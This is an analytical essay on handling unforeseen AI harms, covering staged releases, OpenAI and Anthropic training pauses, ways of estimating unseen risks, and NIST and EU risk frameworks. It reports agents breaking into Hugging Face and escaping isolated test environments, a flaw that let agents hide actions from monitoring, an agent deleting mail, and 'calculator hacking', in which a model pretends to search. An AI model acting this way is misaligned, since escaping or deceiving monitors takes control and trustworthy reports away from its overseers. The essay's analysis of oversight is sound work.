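Rollback means returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with a flattering version of GPT-4o. It restores the software but can't undo what has already happened. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting websites. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post drawing on several news reports, the company said that it had worked to remove most of the images and could not notify the people whose images had been posted.

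It is therefore often better to limit what an agent can do in the first place. An office might let an agent read and draft email but require a person's approval before it sends or deletes anything. The software should enforce the limit, because a model can lose track of a written instruction, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did when it deleted her mail. OpenAI now isolates riskier research from the internet and its other networks, and it designed the barriers so that breaking through one is not enough to get out. It estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. Limits also make an agent less useful, and customers who have to approve every click may switch the limits off.

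### What a trial release saves

In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI product to 100 million people. There is a 5 per cent chance that the product has a hidden defect that would injure one user in 10,000. If the defect exists, and the company releases the product to everybody at once, and nobody notices the defect until every user has been exposed to it, 10,000 people will be injured. Since the chance that the defect exists is 5 per cent, the expected number of injuries is 500.

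Now suppose the company tries the product on 1 million people first, and has a 90 per cent chance of noticing any defect and fixing it before going further. The trial does not protect its participants. A defect would injure 100 of them, so the trial adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 expected injuries. The other 99 million users are at risk only if there is a defect and the company misses it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The defect would then injure 9,900 of them, which adds 0.005 × 9,900 = 49.5 expected injuries. The total is 54.5.

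In general, if q is the chance of a defect, r the chance that it injures any one user, N the number of users, n the number in the trial and d the chance of noticing the defect,

expected injuries = q × r × [n + (1 − d)(N − n)]

| Chance of noticing the defect in the trial | Expected injuries | Chance that the defect injures all 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 500 | 5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | about 253 | 2.5 per cent |
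| 90 per cent | about 55 | 0.5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | about 10 | 0.05 per cent |

Nearly all of the saving depends on d. A trial in which nobody would notice the defect saves nothing, however careful it looks.

The trial also imposes a cost on the 99 million people who have to wait. If it lasts three months and the product is worth a dollar a month to each of them, they lose $297 million in total. The trial prevents about 445 injuries on average, so the delay costs roughly $667,000 per injury prevented. That may be worth paying to prevent a stroke but not a sprained thumb.

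The comparison is harder if the product itself protects people. Suppose it would prevent one injury a month for every million users. Over three months, 297 of the people waiting suffer injuries that the product would have prevented, but the trial still prevents more than that. At two a month per million, the figure is 594, and the delay causes more injuries than it prevents. The two are equal at 1.5 a month per million. This calculation illustrates Sunstein's objection, but it assumes that an injury the product causes and one it fails to prevent count equally, which many people would dispute.

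### Where staging fails

The arithmetic depends on the harm appearing during the trial, and some harms develop too slowly. Doctors began prescribing the hormone DES to pregnant women around 1940, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. If years of relying on a chatbot make children worse at reasoning, a three-month trial won't reveal it. The chance of noticing such a harm is close to zero, so the expected number of injuries goes back up to 500. A company could run a longer trial, but the cost of delay would grow every month, and competitors would probably not wait.

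Other harms appear only at scale. A navigation app can send one driver down a quiet street without bothering anybody, but sending thousands blocks the street. The example also depended on each user facing the same risk however many others there are, which is not the case if the harm comes from users' agents dealing with one another. The number of possible pairs among n agents is n(n − 1)/2, so a trial with 1 per cent of the users contains only about 0.01 per cent of the pairs. The trial is even less likely to reveal a harm that needs three agents to meet. Simulations with many agents can help, as Vaid's experiments on cheating did, but somebody has to guess which interactions to simulate.

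Catastrophes that can happen only once are a worse problem, because trial and error requires that people survive the errors and can repair the damage. If a single failure could bring down a power grid or help someone start an epidemic, the trial itself exposes the public to the danger. Having few users does not limit the harm, because one agent can affect any number of people who have never used it.

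Finally, a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted them publicly online. A developer can sensibly offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, if at all, which leaves time to find some of the problems. Even then, a thief could publish the weights without the developer's consent.

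### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, so no public release schedule would have helped. Companies therefore need to be able to stop work during development as well. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code in its research systems or using tools that could reach the internet until it had found safer ways for them to do so. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a program rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

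OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, the company had promised to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. It had evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level. But Parekh dates the pause to late July, and OpenAI dates its finding about Astra to 7 August. The company seems to have paused on its own judgement before its policy required it to, which was sensible, but voluntary pauses like this would be hard to rely on.

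Despite the pause, another OpenAI agent found a way out of its isolated test environment on 20 September. Parekh reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, but that staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within half an hour that such an alert is false. Even so, the response was much faster than in July, when the break-in went on for days. The first pause may have helped the company notice escapes more than it helped prevent them.

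OpenAI announced a second pause on 26 September and resumed training on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The exercise also exposed, apparently unintentionally, a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that would have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released a corrected version.

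These are good uses of a pause, but outsiders have little way of judging whether five days were enough. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither group had verified the fixes.

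A pause at one company also leaves the others free to continue. In his September letter, Casar asked Anthropic whether it would pause comparable training runs or releases until METR had finished an independent review of Anthropic's own incidents.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

By late November, both companies were proposing a more organised way to slow development of the most capable models. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company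 that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman want the rules to apply to everybody so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of n tokens (words or parts of words), and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

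loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity means better prediction and usually a more capable model.

A limit of this sort avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma. People can set it without first identifying a hazard, because it restricts general ability and so may prevent whatever harms that ability would have brought. It also prevents unforeseen benefits.

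But perplexity measures the raw model, before reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. He estimated that, among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap led them to focus entirely on other kinds of training.

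Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has reservations too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's own figures for loss and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing development would have to make up for them. A limit on loss would miss surprises that come from later training. It would not have prevented, for example, the hostility that Betley and colleagues produced in GPT-4o by training it further on insecure code.

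In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In a December post, Parekh contrasts this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

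The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise. Two weeks looks short for catching unforeseen behaviour. Anthropic took about three months to discover the April break-in and seven to discover the January one, so even the longest wait Amodei proposes might have ended before anybody knew about them. Anthropic may be quicker now that it knows what to look for, at least with the same kind of incident.

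The company has made larger changes too. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. It has also put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work and quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is long enough to fix known security problems and run many more tests, but not to find out how using a model for a year affects people.

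Amodei rejects a complete stop because he thinks it would be infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His plan is a compromise between precaution and trial and error, and critics on the precautionary side object to Anthropic's part in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other companies to do the same, even if it also encourages them to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate.

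In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written in September after Amodei's first essay, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei's request for legislation partly answers the objection to self-policing, but no such law exists yet, so Anthropic can still shorten its 14-day wait whenever it likes.

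## Estimating the chance of something nobody has seen

In the invented example, the case for a trial release depended on a 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect. A real company would have to estimate that chance. Engineers can test for a defect they already suspect and count how often it appears, but they cannot do this for a defect nobody has imagined.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this predicament limited awareness. In their example, inspired by Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist must choose between releasing a moth that may eat the invasive prickly pear cactus and continuing to pay people to dig the cactus up. She considers only whether or not the moth will eat the cactus. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 that it will and 0.3 that it won't. These add up to one, so she has assigned no probability to the moth eating native plants instead.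 At best, her figures are correct assuming that nothing she left out happens. In reality the moth destroyed the cactus, but other introductions of this kind in Australia ended badly.

Let r be the probability of something unlisted, L the expected loss if only listed things happen, and u the average loss from an unlisted event. Then

expected loss = (1 − r) × L + r × u

The conservationist can work out L, but without r and u she can't work out the total, or even which of her options has the lower one. Still, Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can often predict that they will become aware of something, even when they can't predict what, and that they learn which situations tend to bring surprises. Releasing a new species is more likely to bring a surprise than digging up a cactus.

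### A place for "something else"

The simplest way to use this knowledge is to add a catch-all entry for "something else" with its own probability. The office in the earlier example put its expected loss at $8 an errand. Suppose its staff add a catch-all with a probability of one in a thousand. If the average surprise costs $100, the expected loss rises to $8.09, and if it costs $10 million, to about $10,008.

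Doubling the catch-all's probability only doubles what it adds, whereas these costs differ by a factor of 100,000. The hard part is therefore usually estimating the catch-all's utility, meaning how good or bad the outcome would be for the person deciding. Past surprises are a poor guide to that utility, because a few enormous losses can dominate the average and the record may not contain one yet.

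The economists Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, worked out what it would mean to give such an entry a utility. In one of their examples, the choice is between an old medicine that has shown no side effects in years of use and a new one that did better in tests but might have effects nobody has thought of. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old medicine cures 60 per cent of patients and fails in the rest, while the new one cures 70 per cent, fails in 25 per cent and does something unexpected in 5 per cent. If a cure is worth 1 and a failure 0, the old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.05u, where u is now the utility of the unexpected effect. The new medicine is better if u is above −2. A mild rash would presumably be well above that and a stroke well below it, but the patient has no idea which to expect.

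Karni and Vierø proved that if the patient's choices satisfy seven conditions, most of them standard in expected utility theory, she chooses as if she had given "none of the above" both a probability and a utility, u. She doesn't have to write u down, because it can be inferred from her choices. For example, if she would bet that the new medicine is more likely to work but takes the old one, she is evidently worried about something that is not on the list. But the inferred utility measures her fear of the unknown, or her excitement about it. A timid patient and a reckless one can both satisfy all seven conditions, so neither can learn the right figure from the theory.

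In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all is well defined. "Everything else" means all possibilities except the listed ones, and someone who can't describe all the possibilities can't say what is left. They allow that people may have beliefs about such vague propositions, but they are not convinced that a rational person must. The problem seems manageable for a safety team, which can define its catch-all as any incident not covered by the list it wrote before release. The team can later compare incident reports with the list to see whether such an incident happened.

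Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from some surprises but not others. A $500 spending cap limits unexpected purchases, but it doesn't limit harm to other people, since an agent can send a false homicide tip for free. The psychologist Smithson, in *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, advises people to prepare for more surprises than they intuitively expect.

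### When the list grows

In ordinary Bayesian learning, people rule possibilities out and share their probability among the rest, but they have no rule for adding a new possibility. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed one. Each old possibility gives up probability in proportion to how likely it was, so the ratios between the old possibilities stay the same.

Suppose an agent has deleted a company's files. Its engineers blame either a wrong permission setting (probability 0.6) or an unclear instruction (0.4). Then somebody points out that another agent could have sent a message telling it to delete them. If the engineers give this explanation a probability of 0.2, the other two have to share the remaining 0.8:

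permission setting: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

unclear instruction: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The permission setting is still one and a half times as likely as the instruction. If the engineers later rule out the message, ordinary Bayesian learning returns the probabilities to 0.6 for the permission setting and 0.4 for the instruction. The rule doesn't determine the message's probability, so the engineers have to estimate the 0.2 themselves.

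Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had told him she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning his surprise party. This would explain the lie, which was presumably his main reason for suspecting an affair, so the affair should lose more probability than the friendship.

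The engineers could be in the same position. Perhaps they suspected an unclear instruction mainly because they found a reference in the agent's log to an order that nobody remembered giving. A message from another agent would explain that reference just as well, so most of the new explanation's 0.2 should come from the unclear instruction, leaving perhaps 0.58 for the permission setting and 0.22 for the instruction. Ratios can also shift because the world changes. In Smithson's example, a new strain of a virus appears. If recovering from it protects people better against strain B than against strain A, then A will become more common relative to B.

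*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) offers a test for when the ratios should stay fixed. A patient has disease A with probability 1/2, and diseases B and C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which he had never heard of, and that his test results exclude one of them. If he considers the variants equally likely, C loses half of its probability, and after rescaling, the probabilities of A, B and C are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news did not contradict any part of either, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice. If a discovery contradicts part of every possibility on the list, Piermont's rule permits almost any change.

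This is reasonable but not very helpful. Keeping the old ratios is a good default once engineers have checked whether the discovery undermines their reasons for believing any of the old explanations.

### Knowing that one is unaware

People who follow the original form of reverse Bayesianism assume after each discovery that their list of possibilities is complete. Karni and Vierø's 2014 model corrects this by keeping a catch-all on the list for possibilities not yet discovered. A discovery can make the catch-all smaller or larger. Each time explorers found an unknown region, fewer remained to be found, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask.

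Suppose the engineers started with 0.54 for the permission setting, 0.36 for the instruction and 0.10 for a catch-all, "something else". They might take 0.04 for the new explanation out of the catch-all, leaving 0.06 there and the old explanations unchanged. But if the discovery convinced them that they understood their agents less well than they had thought, they could give the new explanation 0.05 and raise the catch-all to 0.15, which would leave 0.48 and 0.32 for the old explanations. Anthropic's discoveries in 2026 were arguably unsettling in this way. After finding three break-ins, the company found a fourth, and then found visa applications and a homicide tip, which were not break-ins.

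Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Ambiguity and Awareness*, suggest that someone who knows she is missing something should use a range of probabilities. In their example, a policy-maker wants to know whether a cheap hygiene campaign will contain an epidemic. She knows that success depends on how well people comply, but she hasn't realised that household size matters too. The chance of success is about 35 or 64 per cent, depending on household size. She therefore can't explain why trials in different countries give conflicting results, and can say only that the chance lies between those figures. Once she learns about household size and how common each type of household is, she can narrow the range to 48 per cent.

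Reporting a range like this is more honest than reporting an average of the trials, which might not fit any actual country. But the policy-maker could find the ends of the range only because she had trials from several countries. A company with an entirely new kind of product has no similar evidence, so its range might be too wide to use.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

The catch-all also needs a probability, and intuition is an unreliable way to estimate it. Smithson and Yiyun Shou showed people a sample of English words ending in "ak" and asked how many such words there are. People whose sample included words ending in "eak", such as "speak", gave higher estimates, apparently because the sample helped them remember more. Similarly, a safety team that has just read about break-ins might think of many more ways to break in but no ways to misuse a form.

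Counting works better. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

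Suppose a register contains 1,000 reports of AI incidents, and 60 kinds of incident appear exactly once. The missing mass is about 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6 per cent, so about six of the next 100 reports should be of a kind not in the register.

This works because any report in the register can be treated as if it had just arrived. It would look new if no other report were of the same kind, which is true of 60 of the 1,000. If the next report is typical of those already there, it has about a 6% chance of being new.

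The missing mass can be small even when many kinds are missing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes an estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used. His works run to 884,647 words, of which 14,376 appear exactly once, so only about 1.6 per cent of the words in a newly discovered play should be new.

In simulations with 100 possible kinds, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed close to the true missing mass. What mathematicians can guarantee is much weaker. According to a result that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error with N observations is no more than

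1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N)

For 1,000 reports this is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee covers anything from zero to 22 per cent. For 100,000 reports it is 1.6 points.

Both results assume that the observations are independent and that the world doesn't change between them. AI incident reports break these assumptions. One newspaper story leads to others about the same event, and if every incident were recorded at least twice, no kind of incident would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero. Companies also keep releasing new models, so last year's reports describe systems that many people no longer use.

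Reporting is also uneven. A chatbot that insults a celebrity gets into the news, but a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. The estimate therefore applies at best to future reports, which may be very different from future harms.

The answer also depends on how finely the reports are sorted. The missing mass is 100 per cent if every report counts as its own kind, and zero if they all count as "AI caused harm". In a useful division, each kind needs its own precaution, but people will disagree about where to draw the lines.

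Finally, the estimate does not cover severity. The new 6 per cent could all be misaddressed invoices, or it could include a power cut across half a country. Good–Turing can supply r in the formula for expected loss, but not u.

Few people have applied the method to the risks of releasing AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet situations that were absent from its data or too rare there for it to handle reliably.

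### What a clean test record shows

Good–Turing needs some observations of the thing in question. Often a team has tested for a specific failure and never seen it. Suppose the failure has probability p in each test and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

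(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, a team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For a product that people use 100 million times a day, the rule gives these figures:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the tests cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
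| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with as many as 30,000 failures a day. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number might be zero. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the harm. That many failures would hardly matter if they were clumsy sentences, but would be disastrous if they were dangerous medical advice.

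Even this ceiling holds only if the testers recognise failures and the tests resemble real use. Summer Yue's trial on a small inbox did not resemble real use.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

No company can run 300 million tests for every failure it worries about, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a model's replies vary. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might agree to it on the thousandth attempt. Researchers can tell a request that almost worked from one that was never going to work by measuring how likely a harmful reply is, rather than just recording the refusal.

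Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The more requests a model receives, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be, and Jones and colleagues found that this happens at a predictable rate. If p is the probability that the worst request draws a harmful reply, they calculate a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the score of the worst one rises by about the same amount. The researchers draw a straight line through the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests draws a harmful reply once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the score keeps rising by the same amount, the exponent will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in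 requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then draw a harmful reply about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. That is a wide margin, but a company that sees no harmful replies in a small test would otherwise have little basis for an estimate. Underestimates are the more harmful mistake because they make a company feel safe. In forecasts of the worst request, their method gave too low a figure 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the requests rather than only the most dangerous.

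The forecasts covered sets of requests at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model answers billions of requests. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model will change their approach until something works. The line depends on just ten scores, so an unlucky choice of test requests can tilt it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper, describes another way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a given request. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample its replies, and correct for how much less likely the original model was to give each one. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance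 of containing no harmful reply.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The researchers start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst replies, and search nearby for prompts that produce even worse ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. But they generate their prompts mathematically, from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

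The best evidence on real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's reply with one from a newer model. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies, and later compared these rates with the rates after the newer model's release. Across several releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

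Some forecasts were much worse. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the researchers had predicted. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But they were better for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the kinds a company most needs to know about.

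OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, behaviour near that rate could still occur about 500 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

### Bounding kinds that nobody has listed

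The rule of three and the forecasts of rare behaviour concern unseen instances of a known kind of failure, since somebody must first decide what to count. If the tests are realistic, statistics can put a useful upper limit on how often such failures happen. Limiting the frequency of completely unknown kinds of failure requires stronger assumptions.

Williams and colleagues also tried this, with about 700,000 items from real ChatGPT use after the release of GPT-5.4. An automated audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. A kind that occurred in about one in 35,000 items (0.00286 per cent) should have appeared about 20 times, with a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, so the chance of missing any that common is at most ten times as high, or 5 per cent. They also assumed that the items were independent and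 that the audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

The seemingly arbitrary limit of ten kinds has little effect on the bound, which rises only to about 0.0034 per cent if the limit is 100. The bound depends far more on whether the audit works. The audit would have caught calculator hacking in an earlier model, but that behaviour was fairly common. The study also left out conversations with file attachments and all use through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about agents that act on outside systems.

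The bound does not apply to kinds of harm the audit cannot detect, however many conversations the researchers examine. For example, if a chatbot slowly made children worse at reasoning, each reply might look helpful, and the researchers would find no new kind of harm.

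## What risk frameworks require for unknown risks

A risk framework sets out how an organisation finds risks, judges how serious they are and reduces them. Laws, official guidance and company policies on AI all follow roughly this sequence, which normally starts with a list of risks. The later steps cover only the risks on the list, so nobody tests for a missing harm, limits it or takes responsibility for it. To protect people from unforeseen harms, a framework must therefore require action on harms outside the list. It can require organisations to keep looking for unlisted harms and respond when one appears, or to take precautions that work whatever the harm is.

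### NIST's four functions

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. Any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI can follow the framework, which divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and responds to incidents.

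Much of this depends on the list that people draw up under Map. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to evaluate risks to safety, security, privacy and fairness "as identified in the map function", and to prioritise the treatment of "documented" risks. But several provisions go beyond the list:

| Provision | What the organisation should have |
|---|---|
| Map 5.2 | Staff and routines for collecting feedback on a system's impacts, including unanticipated ones |
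| Measure 1.1 | A record of the risks that it will not or cannot measure |
| Measure 3.1 | Staff, methods and records for regularly identifying and tracking "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", using evidence such as how the system performs in use |
| Manage 2.3 | A procedure that staff follow, once somebody has spotted a risk that nobody knew about before, to deal with it and recover from its effects |
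| Manage 2.4 | A way to override or switch off a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and somebody responsible for doing so |

Measure 3.1 comes closest to requiring organisations to look for unknown risks. They can follow it without knowing what the risks are, by comparing what a system does with what it was meant to do. If Anthropic had routinely checked what its model was submitting to websites, a reviewer who had never thought about police forms would still have found the false homicide tip odd. Staff can likewise follow Manage 2.4 by switching a system off before they understand why it is misbehaving.

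The duty to respond in Manage 2.3 begins only when somebody identifies the risk. NIST leaves the frequency of reviews to each organisation and doesn't specify how soon people should find a problem. The whole framework is also voluntary, and organisations may choose the provisions that suit them, so a company can truthfully say that it uses the framework while leaving out Measure 3.1. Some of this looseness is unavoidable in guidance meant for hospitals and banks as well as AI companies.

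### Foreseeable risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a law, and its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, has to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. In the current text, which is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, this process has four steps:

- (a) identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
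- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate "other risks possibly arising", using data that the provider gathers once the system is on the market;
- (d) adopt measures to address the risks identified in step (a).

Unforeseen risks enter the process at step (c), but step (d) mentions only the risks from step (a). This shouldn't usually matter, because the provider has to repeat the process, and a risk found in the data will then be a known risk under step (a).

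The gap is in risks from uses the provider did not intend. Suppose customers start using a program for ranking job applicants to decide whom to dismiss, and the data show that it picks out people who have taken sick leave. The provider would have to evaluate this risk, but on a literal reading of step (d) it would not have to address it. A later paragraph refers to reducing the risks identified and evaluated under all of these steps, so a court might well read the duty more broadly.

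Two other limits are clearer. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving customers adequate technical information. If most employers in a city bought the same hiring program, an applicant it ranked badly might be unable to find work there, and the provider could do little about that by changing the program's design. Providers also have to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance. These tests work well for expected failures but are unlikely to reveal one that nobody thought to measure.

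Article 9 doesn't bind anyone yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until those dates, the Act doesn't oblige providers to gather the data that step (c) depends on.

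### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from a year later. Companies can meet them by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume companies that follow the Code comply with the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance by other means.

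The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns "systemic" risks, meaning those that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

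Signatories to the Code must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others by listing candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, they must take account of incidents, near misses and what they have learned from monitoring their models in use. They then analyse the candidates and decide which are systemic risks of the model. The Code's examples of candidates include major accidents, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power.

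Of all the frameworks, the Code has the most definite requirement to add to the list. It also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but a company does this testing as part of analysing each systemic risk it has already identified. Testers studying cyberattacks might notice that a model invents witness statements, but the Code doesn't require anyone to look for that.

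A safety margin gives more general protection. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to allow for errors in its own assessment, because capabilities may improve later, people may get around safeguards, and similar assessments have a poor record. Engineers build bridges to bear more than the heaviest load they expect, without needing to know what the extra load would be. A safety margin likewise gives some protection against mistakes that nobody has identified.

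The definition of "systemic" is the main limit on these requirements. A false police tip would not qualify as a systemic risk, because much weaker models can invent one and it has no significant impact on the EU market. A chatbot that slowly made children worse at reasoning might not qualify either, if older models had the same effect.

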